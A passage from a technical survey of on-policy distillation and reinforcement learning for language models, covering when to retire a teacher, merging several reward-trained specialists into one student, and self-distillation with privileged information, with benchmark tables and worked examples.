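If the distance has stopped shrinking, g·h is at least λ‖h‖², so it is positive unless h is zero. When g·h is positive, the teacher's term slows the growth of the reward, and removing it would add ηλ g·h to the next step's gain. But g·h can be positive while the distance is still shrinking, so the rule may react late. The calculation also covers only the next step, so the teacher may still be useful later.

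Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The teacher was the same size as the student, but it was also given written advice about the tasks and had been trained with GRPO to use it. With 3-billion-parameter models, the student succeeded on 75.0% of tasks after GRPO and 74.2% after distillation. Using both signals throughout training gave 82.8%, and dropping the teacher's signal at step 60 of 150 gave 93.8%, above the teacher's 79.7%. Dropping it helped less with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adding 2.3 and 3.1 points.

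The evidence for retiring the teacher is stronger than the evidence for the exact rule for when to do it. Changing the thresholds or dropping either condition moved retirement to between steps 50 and 100, and the student scored between 89.0% and 91.4%. These scores come from 128 tasks, so the difference between 89.0% and 93.8% is six tasks. GiGPO, a reward method that assigns credit to individual steps, reached 92.2% without a teacher, two tasks behind, but it was further behind on a shopping benchmark.

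In another test, Yu and colleagues reintroduced the teacher at step 90. The student stopped improving, while the one that continued training on the reward alone reached a higher score. Keeping the teacher's weight constant led to the same trade-off as in the running example. A weight of 0.1 gave the fastest start but a lower final score than 0.01. With a weight of 0.001, the student learned slowly at first and then gradually caught up.

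### The case for joint training

Some of the evidence for separate stages comes from comparisons with joint objectives that give the teacher a large weight. The fixed sums in *SAF-OPD* and *OPDSearch+* use a weight of 1. KDRL, the joint method of Xu and colleagues, uses about 0.002, though the numbers are only roughly comparable because the losses are scaled differently. At that weight, joint training beat both distillation alone and RL alone, even with equal training time. Distilled RL, which uses the teacher only to divide credit within successful answers, also improved on a 1:1 sum without a separate stage.

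LUFFY, which puts the teacher's answers into GRPO groups, also did better than imitating teacher-written text and then training with rewards, especially outside mathematics. Such imitation prepared students poorly in Dong and colleagues' experiments too. But it worked well in *OPDSearch+*, where the student scored 41.85% after the reward stage. That student was a base model with little experience of using a search engine, so it may have had more to gain from demonstrations.

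Few of these studies match total compute. *Residual Advantage* comes closest, since its two-stage run and its single-stage method both processed 34,560 student answers. Ye and colleagues report that their two stages took about 48 GPU-hours in total, similar to an earlier reward-only method, but don't give a separate figure for the joint run. Dong and colleagues explicitly exclude the compute used for preparation. Their distilled students had seen 100,000 additional prompts before the reward stage, so the advantage over direct reward training doesn't show how best to use a fixed compute budget.

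Sang and colleagues hold the number of checked problems fixed, but GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter teacher takes several times as much compute per token as GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter student. A developer who can reuse the teacher for many students would spread that compute across them. In *RetireOPD*, every student trained for 150 steps, but the teacher needed its own GRPO run. The comparison with joint training is fairer than the one with GRPO alone, because joint training used the same teacher.

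Joint training can also preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, which separate stages can't easily do. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) trains a model on search rewards while distilling from expert teachers for several other domains, so that the model keeps its general abilities as it specialises. If distillation ended before the reward stage, nothing in the objective would preserve those abilities.

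## Merging several reward-trained teachers into one student

Large-model developers now often reverse the order of stages. They first use reward training to produce a separate teacher for each kind of task, then use on-policy distillation to merge the teachers into one student.

A developer fine-tunes a base model on general examples, copies it several times and trains each copy with reinforcement learning in one domain, such as mathematics, programming or tool use. These copies become the teachers, and the student is usually another copy of the same fine-tuned model. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), the student writes answers to prompts from all the domains, and the teacher for each prompt's domain scores the tokens. The loss for any one prompt is the same as with a single teacher.

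The Chinese company Xiaomi adopted this pipeline because improving one skill in a shared model often makes another worse. Lambert points out that it also lets a growing organisation divide the work, with each group training its own teacher.

### Which recipes keep the task reward

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active at a time. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), each token gets the weight

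dₜ + α Â

where dₜ is the log-ratio from the specialist for that domain and Â is an advantage based on the outcome, such as GRPO's. This is a joint objective in which α plays roughly the role of 1/β, so its optimum can lie beyond the teachers. The Xiaomi team compared this update with the reward alone and with distillation alone on mathematics and programming, and reports that the joint version matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most domains. The table shows some of the final scores.

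| Benchmark | How the best teacher was trained | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Reward | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT (mathematics) | Reward | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Reward | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Reward | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | Student's own starting version | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
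| BrowseComp (web research) | Imitation | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student outscored its best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, but by less than a point on six of those. These scores all come from the joint update, so they don't show how much the reward contributed.

Two other developers merge without a task reward. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers trained seven specialists and switched off the grading of answers during merging. Their student writes only one answer per prompt, too few for GRPO. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists by reverse KL over the full vocabulary. Only one specialist scores each answer, so scoring takes no more computation with twelve teachers than with one. But twelve 250-billion-parameter models don't fit on the accelerators together, so the developers keep them in ordinary memory and load each one when it is needed.

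NVIDIA trains Nemotron-Cascade 2 by reward in one domain after another, which can erode skills learned earlier. According to Song and Zheng, NVIDIA then picks the strongest checkpoints for each domain, including the initial fine-tuned model, and distils from them using the log-ratios of sampled tokens. Because these teachers come from the same run, NVIDIA doesn't have to train them separately.

*Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 merges more than ten teachers and that Kimi K3 uses nine, divided by domain and by how long they reason. Song and Zheng describe DeepSeek-V4's teacher signal as dense, but that doesn't show whether it is combined with a task reward. *P²-MOPD* (2026) also lists a 2026 NVIDIA report as an example of merging specialists this way.

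### How several teachers combine

If each prompt has only one teacher, there are no differences between teachers to reconcile. Some methods use several teachers on the same prompt and give teacher k a weight wₖ, with the weights summing to 1. The direction of the KL divergence then determines what the student learns.

With forward KL, the student minimises Σₖ wₖ KL(Tₖ‖π). Cross-entropy is linear in the teacher's probabilities, so the optimum is the ordinary weighted average, Σₖ wₖ Tₖ(y). With reverse KL, the logarithms of the teachers' probabilities are averaged instead:

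Σₖ wₖ KL(π‖Tₖ) = KL(π‖G) − log Z, where G(y) = T₁(y)^w₁ × T₂(y)^w₂ × … / Z

Z is again a normalising constant, so the optimum is G, a normalised geometric mean. Di and colleagues derive both results for complete answers, and *Distill What You Trust* (2026) gives the reverse-KL identity for the next token at a fixed prefix.

Suppose two equally weighted teachers guide the student on the program from the running example. The first is an expert, and the second almost never writes A.

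| Answer | Reward | Expert | Second teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.450 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.295 | 0.747 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.255 | 0.249 |
| Expected reward | | 0.954 | 0.300 | 0.627 | 0.452 |

Under forward KL, the expert contributes 0.45 to A's probability regardless of the probability the second teacher gives A. Under reverse KL, the second teacher's low probability for A nearly eliminates it. Di and colleagues prove that even a teacher with a small weight can have this effect if its probability for the correct answers is low enough. With a weight of 0.1 in this example, the second teacher could push A below 1% by making it about 65 units of log-probability less likely than B. That gap is large in total, but over 1,000 tokens it averages only 0.065 per token.

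At the forward-KL optimum, the student averages the teachers' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the better teacher's on a given prompt. A student that matches their geometric mean can do better than both teachers or worse than both. If both teachers are right half the time, but one gives two wrong answers probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 and the other gives them the reverse, the merged student is right 62.5% of the time. If each teacher is right 70% of the time but they use different correct solutions, each giving the other's a probability of 0.001, the merged student is right only 15% of the time, because the only answer with substantial probability under both teachers is wrong.

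Reverse KL does have an advantage when the second teacher is uninformative. In an example from Di and colleagues with ten possible answers, the expert has a weight of 0.9 and the other teacher gives every answer the same probability. If the expert gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, reverse KL's geometric mean keeps it at 0.98, while the average lowers it to 0.90. If the expert gives the right answer less than about 0.76, the average gives it a higher probability than the geometric mean does.

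Long answers cause a further problem for sequence-level reverse KL. Di and colleagues consider an expert that chooses the right first token 99% of the time and is then 99% sure of each later token. After the wrong first token, it chooses at random between two tokens at every step. They then add a completely random teacher with a weight of 0.1. The geometric mean gives more weight to prefixes after which the teachers agree, and here they agree after the wrong first token, because both then choose at random. For answers of 100 tokens, the merged student starts correctly only 11% of the time, compared with 98% at the optimum of the local update.

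### One per cent of the tokens

Gao and colleagues studied why a merged student falls short even when every prompt goes to the right specialist teacher. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B-Base on a mixture of tasks, then trained three copies of the resulting model with reinforcement learning and distilled them into a fourth copy. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Instruction following | Average |
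|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Three separate specialists | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| Reward training on all domains | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| Merged weights | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 |
| Plain MOPD | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Open-MOPD | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

Plain MOPD recovered only 36% of the specialists' improvement. It also did worse than merging weights, which adds the specialists' parameter changes to the starting model without further training.

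Gao and colleagues found little conflict between the teachers. When all three teachers scored the same tokens, their probabilities differed by a factor of more than e (about 2.7) on only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens they disagreed on most from training lowered the average score by 0.5 to 0.75 points. Averaging the teachers' log-probabilities wherever they roughly agreed lowered it by 0.83 points.

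The larger problem was that answers differed in length across domains. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens and those in the other domains about 10,500. Raising its share of tokens to a third by sampling alone would have required about 34 times as many of its prompts. Gao and colleagues instead weighted the loss, multiplying it by 32.7 for each instruction-following token and by 0.69 for each mathematics token. This raised the instruction-following score from 43.64 to 47.53, while the mathematics score fell by 0.7 points.

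Equal token shares still don't produce equal updates, because log-ratios shrink at different rates as the student approaches each teacher. Open-MOPD therefore gives more weight to the domains where the student is still furthest from the teacher. Giving more weight to small log-ratios instead caused training to collapse at step 74. Open-MOPD also recalculates the student's probabilities before each of the four updates it makes on a batch, which adds almost no overhead.

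The full method recovered 83% of the specialists' improvement. Part of that gain came from switching to four updates per batch, which alone raised plain MOPD's average to 29.28, or 54% recovery. The balancing and recalculation added the remaining two points or so to the average.

### The full cost

Wu, Yang and colleagues compared the main merging methods in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026), using the same specialists and data. They trained specialists in mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and tool use from two Qwen3 models. IFBench is an instruction-following test. The GPU hours include training the specialists for methods that need them.

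| Method | Average, 4B | Average, 8B | IFBench, 8B | AIME 2026, 8B | GPU hours, 4B | GPU hours, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 63.9 | 53.8 | 42.8 | 39.9 | 5,220 | 4,670 |
| Merged weights | 63.7 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 5,220 | 4,670 |
| Reward training on all domains | 62.3 | 54.6 | 37.9 | 47.2 | 3,042 | 3,138 |
| MOPD | 63.3 | 53.2 | 42.8 | 41.0 | 5,960 | 5,569 |

The distillation stage took 741 and 899 GPU hours. Including the specialists' training, MOPD used 1.14 and 1.19 times as much compute as training the specialists alone, and nearly twice as much as training one model on all the rewards. A developer who already has the specialists only needs to run the distillation stage, but merging the specialists' weights takes almost no compute and scored about as well on average.

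MOPD's advantage was even performance across domains. With the 8-billion-parameter model, both alternatives lost about five points on IFBench, while the distilled student matched the instruction-following specialist. Instruction following gains little from training in the other domains, so methods that blend all the domains tend to weaken it.

In *MOPD-Router* (2026), selecting the teacher by a computed score instead of a fixed domain label increased GPU time per token by 9% to 18%. Two of the three scoring rules still reduced total GPU hours, because the students trained with them wrote shorter answers.

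### When the merged student can beat its teachers

Without a task reward, the goal of MOPD is at most to match the score of a system that sends each question to the right specialist. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, MOPD made at least 70% of its total gain in the first third of training, then leveled off and finished 0.6 points below the specialists with both models.

Before the student has fully copied its teachers, though, skills can transfer between domains. Wu and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised a science score by about five points, almost as much as training on science did. A student learning from both teachers can therefore outperform the science specialist at science, at least for a while. In *Train4Merge* (2026), a student with three reward-trained teachers improved 1.38 times as much as the teachers had.

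The figure was 85% with imitation-trained teachers, even though those teachers had the higher average score. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports a similar split: a Qwen3-4B student recovered the skills of a reward-trained finance teacher but had difficulty recovering those of imitation-trained teachers for medicine and tool use. MiMo-V2-Flash's largest shortfall, on BrowseComp, was also against an imitation-trained teacher. A likely reason is that reward training keeps a teacher closer to the student than imitation does. Consistent with this, *MOPD* (2026) found that teachers with the same origin as the student were critical for stable training. With such teachers, a Qwen3-30B-A3B student closed 91% to 95% of the gap in every domain.

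The student's starting point matters for the same reason. *No Pain, More Gain* found that teachers were better at continuing answers begun by a student with merged weights than answers begun by a student fine-tuned on the domains, even when the merged student was no better by itself. But careful distillation may not always be necessary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched MOPD, and merging weights recovered most of the gains.

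Transfer between domains doesn't necessarily bring new solutions. On AIME problems, Wu and colleagues' merged 4-billion-parameter students beat the base model at pass@1, but none had a detectable lead by pass@32. All five specialist teachers were reward-trained from that base model, so this result has the same likely explanation as Cui and colleagues' single-teacher result.

To reliably outperform the specialists, the student needs a task reward, either during merging, as in MiMo-V2-Flash, or afterwards. Xiaomi's report also proposes returning the merged student to the specialist stage and training copies of it with rewards to produce stronger teachers for the next round. Each round raises the performance the student can reach, but requires training another set of specialists.

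## Teachers that know more than the student can see

Most of the teachers discussed so far see the same text as their students. A privileged teacher also sees information that the student will not have when it is deployed, such as the solution to the problem. This information makes the teacher better at the task, but it can also make the teacher's advice impossible for the student to follow. The student can then end up far from the best policy it could have learned.

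### The imitation gap

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates the problem with two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the correct door earns 1 and opening the other earns 0. Listening reduces the reward by 0.1 but reveals where the tiger is. The teacher is given the tiger's location, so it opens the correct door at once. The student's best policy is to listen first and then open the correct door, for a reward of 0.9. But the teacher never listens, so a student that imitates it doesn't learn to listen. The teacher opens each door in half of the games, so the student learns to pick one at random and earns 0.5 on average.

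Imitating the teacher can give the student less reward than it could get, even when it has no way to find out which door is correct. In a second version of the example, the student can't listen, and the left door gives a reward of 2 when it is correct, while the right door still gives 1. The imitating student again opens each door half the time and gets 0.75 on average, but it would get 1 on average by always opening the left door. It can't learn from the teacher's actions that the left door's reward is larger, because the teacher picks the correct door whatever the rewards are.

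Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general result. If a sufficiently flexible student minimises the cross-entropy to the teacher, it ends at

π(a | o) = E[ T(a | s) | the student sees o ]

This is the average of the teacher's policy over all the situations s that look the same to the student, weighted by how often each occurs in training. Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between student and teacher the imitation gap.

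The formula is the same as for merging several teachers with forward KL, with one teacher for each value of the hidden information. Reverse KL gives the geometric mean instead, which favours actions that the teacher allows in every case. Suppose the teacher opens the correct door 98% of the time, listens 1.99% of the time and opens the tiger's door 0.01% of the time. A student trained with forward KL listens 2% of the time, and one trained with reverse KL listens about half the time. Reverse KL helps here only because the teacher almost never opens a given door in one of the two cases, but listens about 2% of the time in both.

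Reward training after imitation may not repair the damage. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, the first of four doors needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other three, chosen at random, gives 2, and the remaining two give −2. The teacher is told which door gives 2 and opens it. The student can't see which door that is, so by imitating the teacher it learns to pick among those three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. The student would do best to learn the code, but after imitation it hardly ever tries the first door, so reward training starts from a worse position than it would with no teacher.

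### Following the teacher only where the student can

The remedy of Weihs and colleagues, ADVISOR, weights imitation and reward separately in each situation:

w(s) H(T, π) + (1 − w(s)) × reward loss

ADVISOR sets w by training an auxiliary policy that sees only what the student sees and is trained only to imitate the teacher. The weight w is near 1 where the auxiliary policy matches the teacher closely and falls towards zero where it can't. Before the student listens, the auxiliary policy gives each door equal probability while the teacher puts all its probability on one, so their KL is log 2, or 0.69. The reward then gets more weight and can teach the student to listen. After the student listens, the two policies agree, so imitation gets most of the weight.

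This switching is finer than TGRL's single weight. On 13 tasks, including navigation in simulated homes, ADVISOR did better than imitation, reward training, and fixed combinations of the two. But it detects only advice that the student can't reproduce, so it misses wrong advice that the student can. Li and colleagues object that such methods waste an expensive teacher wherever they switch it off.

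Guided Policy Optimization trains the teacher alongside the student. In each round, the teacher, which has information the student lacks, improves its policy using the reward. The student then imitates the teacher, and the teacher starts the next round from the student's policy. If the teacher uses policy mirror descent, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(step size × expected reward), the student's update is also a policy mirror descent step, based on the student's own expected reward.

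The second door game shows why restarting matters. From even odds, with a step size of 1, the teacher's log-odds of choosing left rise by 2 when left is correct and fall by 1 when right is correct. A student that imitates with reverse KL takes the average, a rise of 0.5, and after ten rounds it chooses left 99% of the time. A teacher that has finished training chooses the correct door with probability 1 in both cases, so its guidance no longer reflects the difference in reward.

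In the first game, the average push on each door is 0.5, and the push on listening is −0.1 plus what the student earns afterwards. So the student learns to listen once it earns more than 0.6 after listening.

The practical versions imitate the teacher with forward KL. With such large steps, forward KL would leave the student choosing left only 71% of the time in the second game. These versions limit the size of each step, keep the teacher close to the student instead of resetting it to match the student exactly, and train the student directly on the reward.

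### A model that scores its own attempts

A language model can act as its own privileged teacher if its prompt includes the solution. In On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), introduced by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student sees only the problem and writes an answer. The same model, with a reference solution added to its prompt, then gives its next-token probabilities at every position of that answer. With c for the hidden solution and n for the length of the answer, the loss is

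L = E[ (1/n) Σₜ KL(T(· | sₜ, c)‖π(· | sₜ)) ], with each prefix sₜ drawn from the student

Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher fixed at the starting model, which they found more stable. They also cap how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the loss, because stylistic words otherwise contribute more than mathematical ones. Their method generates one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generates eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

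The table gives averages over three mathematics competitions for Qwen3 models.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Imitation of the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, peak | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, peak | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

OPSD clearly beat GRPO only with the smallest model. With the other two, it led only when comparing peak scores, and it was slightly behind after 100 steps.

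*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which needs no reference solutions. The teacher receives a successful answer from the same group, if there is one, or the environment's response to a failed attempt, such as an error message. SDPO can therefore learn from error messages even when every attempt fails. The basic loss is reverse KL, although Hübotter and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for stability.

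With Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8% on a set of 131 programming problems and GRPO reached 41.2%. Both methods were tested on the problems they trained on, with some test cases held back, so the result shows how well each learned those problems rather than programming in general. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long. SDPO's advantage shrank with smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. SDPO depends on the model's ability to use the feedback, which is probably poor in a weak model.

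SDPO's teacher changes during training. With the current student as the teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher fixed at the start, 49.3% with a moving average that shifts the teacher's parameters 1% of the way towards the student's at each step, and 50.6% with a mixture of the current and starting teachers.

With a moving teacher, training can also end at the wrong policy for a new reason. If the model ignores the extra information, its predictions with and without that information are identical, so the loss is zero regardless of the reward it earns. Hübotter and colleagues block gradients through the teacher to discourage this, but a teacher that shares the student's parameters could still drift toward ignoring the information. With a fixed teacher and forward KL, training instead ends at the average in Weihs and colleagues'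 formula.

A mathematical solution, unlike the tiger's location, follows from the problem, so a sufficiently capable student could work it out. The gap between teacher and student therefore reflects limited ability as well as hidden information.

### Letting the reward set the direction

The simplest way to combine a self-teacher with a task reward is a weighted sum. Hübotter and colleagues weighted the GRPO advantage at 0.9 and the self-teacher's log-ratio at 0.1. This helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably, but at 8 billion parameters it did slightly worse than SDPO alone.

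Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that adding the self-teacher's signal to the reinforcement learning signal gives the teacher the wrong role. When they trained Qwen3-VL-8B with OPSD, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while the model increasingly referred to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. In one answer it corrected itself because "the reference solution says 'No'".

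Their explanation starts from an identity for forward KL:

OPSD loss = KL to the average teacher + mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution

The second term measures how much the solution changes the teacher's choice of token, and a student that can't see the solution can't reduce it. In the door game this term is 0.69, so the loss stays at 0.69 even after the student has learned the average. The average gradient is then zero, but each game still raises the logit of the correct door by 0.5.

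These pushes cancel over random games, but they may not cancel over a fixed training set where each problem has one stored solution. The student can then lower the loss further by memorising which solution belongs to which problem. This is consistent with the references to unseen solutions, but it doesn't show that memorisation caused the whole decline in accuracy.

The method that Yang and colleagues propose, RLSD, lets the reward decide whether a token becomes more or less likely and uses the self-teacher only to adjust how much. Each token's GRPO advantage is multiplied by

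(1 − λ) + λ wₜ

where wₜ is T/π in answers with a positive advantage and π/T in answers with a negative one, limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. In a successful answer, tokens that the solution supports get more credit. In a failed one, they get less blame. Distilled RL, by contrast, adjusts credit only in successful answers.

The multiplier is always positive, so the self-teacher cannot reverse the direction set by the reward. The experiments start with λ at 0.5 and reduce it to zero over 50 steps, so a token's credit changes by at most 10%, and from step 50 onwards the update is ordinary GRPO. Any effect on the final policy must therefore come from the first 50 steps.

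After 200 steps, RLSD averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for OPSD and 52.9% for a weighted sum of GRPO and OPSD. The 2.3-point lead over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment, and it was measured on only one model, so the result needs to be replicated.

### Training the teacher to suit the student

A better-informed teacher can lower the student's reward, just as a better external teacher can. Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, derived the exact condition under which a distillation step follows the reward gradient. Let Q(s, a) be the student's expected reward after token a, and V(s) its expected reward before that choice. For the local reverse-KL update, the step is the reward gradient divided by a positive number β if and only if

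E[ Σₜ ( log [T(aₜ | sₜ, c) / π(aₜ | sₜ)] − [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] / β ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] = 0

with the average over the student's answers. The teacher's log-ratio may differ from the scaled advantage at individual tokens, as long as the differences cancel in the gradient. The simplest teacher that satisfies the condition is

T(a | s, c) ∝ π(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

This teacher's log-ratio equals the scaled advantage plus a constant for each prefix, and the constant's contribution to the update averages to zero. OPDVR's guarantee assumes a teacher of the same form, which favours tokens after which the student itself is likely to succeed. The hidden information is useful only for identifying those tokens.

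For the untrained student in the running example, β = 0.2 gives a teacher that chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.19, 0.73 and 0.09. The first step on A's logit is 0.041, five times the policy gradient's 0.008, but the step on B is also five times as large. A teacher that satisfies the condition exactly therefore doesn't favour a rare answer any more than policy gradient does, though it can give the same update direction with less noise. However, if the student keeps training towards this fixed teacher, A's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.19.

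Calculating Q for every token would take too much compute, so Ardywibowo and colleagues train an approximation of this teacher. In their method, JOLT, one model alternates between being the teacher and the student. As the teacher, it writes answers with the hidden information in its prompt and learns from their rewards, with a KL penalty for moving away from the student. As the student, it writes answers without the hidden information and learns from the teacher's log-ratios. A variant, JOLT+, also trains the student on its own rewards.

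Ardywibowo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the complete method, because both roles update the same parameters. The teacher also learns from the rewards of answers that it finishes itself, so it can still become more likely to take a route that the student can't complete. Only the KL penalty discourages this.

The table compares JOLT with GRPO and OPSD. AppWorld tests the use of simulated apps, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a command line.

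| Training | MATH | Programming | AppWorld | Terminal-Bench, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.4 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 8.3 |
| OPSD | 61.2 | 45.3 | 29.5 | 2.8 |
| JOLT | 72.1 | 47.6 | 51.9 | 6.6 |
| JOLT+ | 72.6 | 49.1 | 72.1 | 11.0 |

Training the teacher gave better results than OPSD on every task. On Terminal-Bench, OPSD left the model below its starting score of 5.2%. JOLT matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics while generating one-thirteenth as many tokens, but it scored below GRPO on both tasks that require long interaction unless the student also received rewards. The Terminal-Bench scores come from one run per method, and the other scores are averages of three runs.

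Ardywibowo and colleagues also compared the student's gradients with estimates of the true reward gradient. GRPO's errors were mostly noise. OPSD's gradients had little noise, but their average direction became increasingly wrong during training. JOLT's gradients also had little noise and stayed closer to the reward gradient.

### Forgetting and collapse

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, SDPO with a fixed teacher scored 56.4% on AIME problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four stages, it scored 34.4%, barely above the starting model's 32.7%. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third stage. GRPO ended above the starting model in every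 category.

Even in mathematics alone, the fast-moving teacher's student reached only 34.4% on AIME. Wang and colleagues instead updated the teacher once every ten steps, moving it 40% of the way to the student each time. The teacher moved about as far in total, but AIME accuracy rose to 55.0%. Resetting the teacher fully to the student every ten steps did slightly better, at 57.5%. A continuously updated teacher probably absorbs the student's latest quirks and immediately reinforces them.

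They also prove that self-distillation can move a model further than necessary to reach a given success rate. Suppose a model gives each of two correct solutions 5% of the time and fails otherwise. The closest policy that succeeds half the time gives each solution 25% of the time, at a KL of 0.51 from the original. A teacher given only the first solution might lead the model to produce that one 45% of the time and the other 5%, which has the same success rate but a KL of 0.69. Earlier work links a larger KL from the starting model to more forgetting.

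Hübotter and colleagues had found the opposite after training on programming alone. The average score on other tests fell by 1.1 points with SDPO and 1.7 with GRPO. Both results can be right, since changes to the model have more chance to accumulate when it trains on several domains in turn.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) questioned whether OPSD's gains come from the hidden solution at all in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. In the original experiments, the Qwen3 student wrote with its thinking mode off, while the teacher scored that output with thinking on. Li and colleagues reproduced this setup, then removed the solution from the teacher's prompt. The test scores are averages over three model sizes on mathematics competitions, with thinking on in every test.

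| Student and teacher in training | Solution shown to teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 53.5 |
| Non-thinking student, thinking teacher | Yes | 56.2 |
| Non-thinking student, thinking teacher | No | 55.4 |
| Both thinking | Yes | 50.7 |

Most of the gain remained when the teacher did not see the solution, so it came mainly from transferring a style of reasoning. When both teacher and student used thinking mode, OPSD lowered the average score. Across five models trained on answers of up to 1,024 tokens, showing the teacher the solution to an unrelated problem worked about as well as showing it the right one (48.5% and 48.6%). Showing it only the correct final answer gave 44.6%. In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, wrong final answers worked at least as well as correct ones.

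OPSD did the most damage soon after fine-tuning. A 4-billion-parameter base model scored 34.7% in mathematics after fine-tuning, then fell to 2.0% after OPSD. Using GRPO instead left it at 33.7%. The fully trained Qwen3-4B lost only 4.4 points with OPSD, so a model that has just learned to reason seems much easier to disrupt.

### Is the hidden information to blame?

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, argues that the harm comes from the kind of information the teacher receives, not from self-distillation itself. On this view, the more the information presupposes the solution, the more likely the student is to memorise it instead of learning from it, so an error message is safer than a worked solution. SDPO's results only partly fit this argument. After 60 steps, students whose teachers saw only the environment's output reached 39.9%, compared with 48.3% when the teacher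 could also see a successful answer. But those answers came from the student itself, so they were probably easier to follow than an expert's.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, also found that it hardly matters whether the hidden solution is correct, but they interpret this more favourably. Their solutions came from a larger expert model, and they suggest that the student benefits from the expert's more advanced reasoning even when its answer is wrong. In ordinary fine-tuning, however, incorrect solutions produced much weaker students. Li and colleagues' results with unrelated solutions leave open the simpler possibility that the extra text mainly changes how the teacher reasons.

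The explanations for OPSD's failures also differ. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites one study that attributes them to averaging teachers and another in which a well-informed teacher discourages the student from expressing uncertainty. The second problem could arise even without memorisation. A teacher that has seen the solution has little need to write "wait, let me check", but the student may need that check to find its mistakes.

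Wang and colleagues still recommend self-distillation where the teacher is stable and its token scores are reliable, and they found it better suited to short, structured tool calls than to long reasoning. It can also take far less compute. In Li and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, training the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 50 steps took 0.66 GPU hours with OPSD and 114 with GRPO, for scores of 38.0% and 37.1%. At 8 billion parameters, OPSD still used less than a hundredth of GRPO's GPU hours, but it lowered the score from 64.1% to 60.8%, compared with 63.4% after GRPO.
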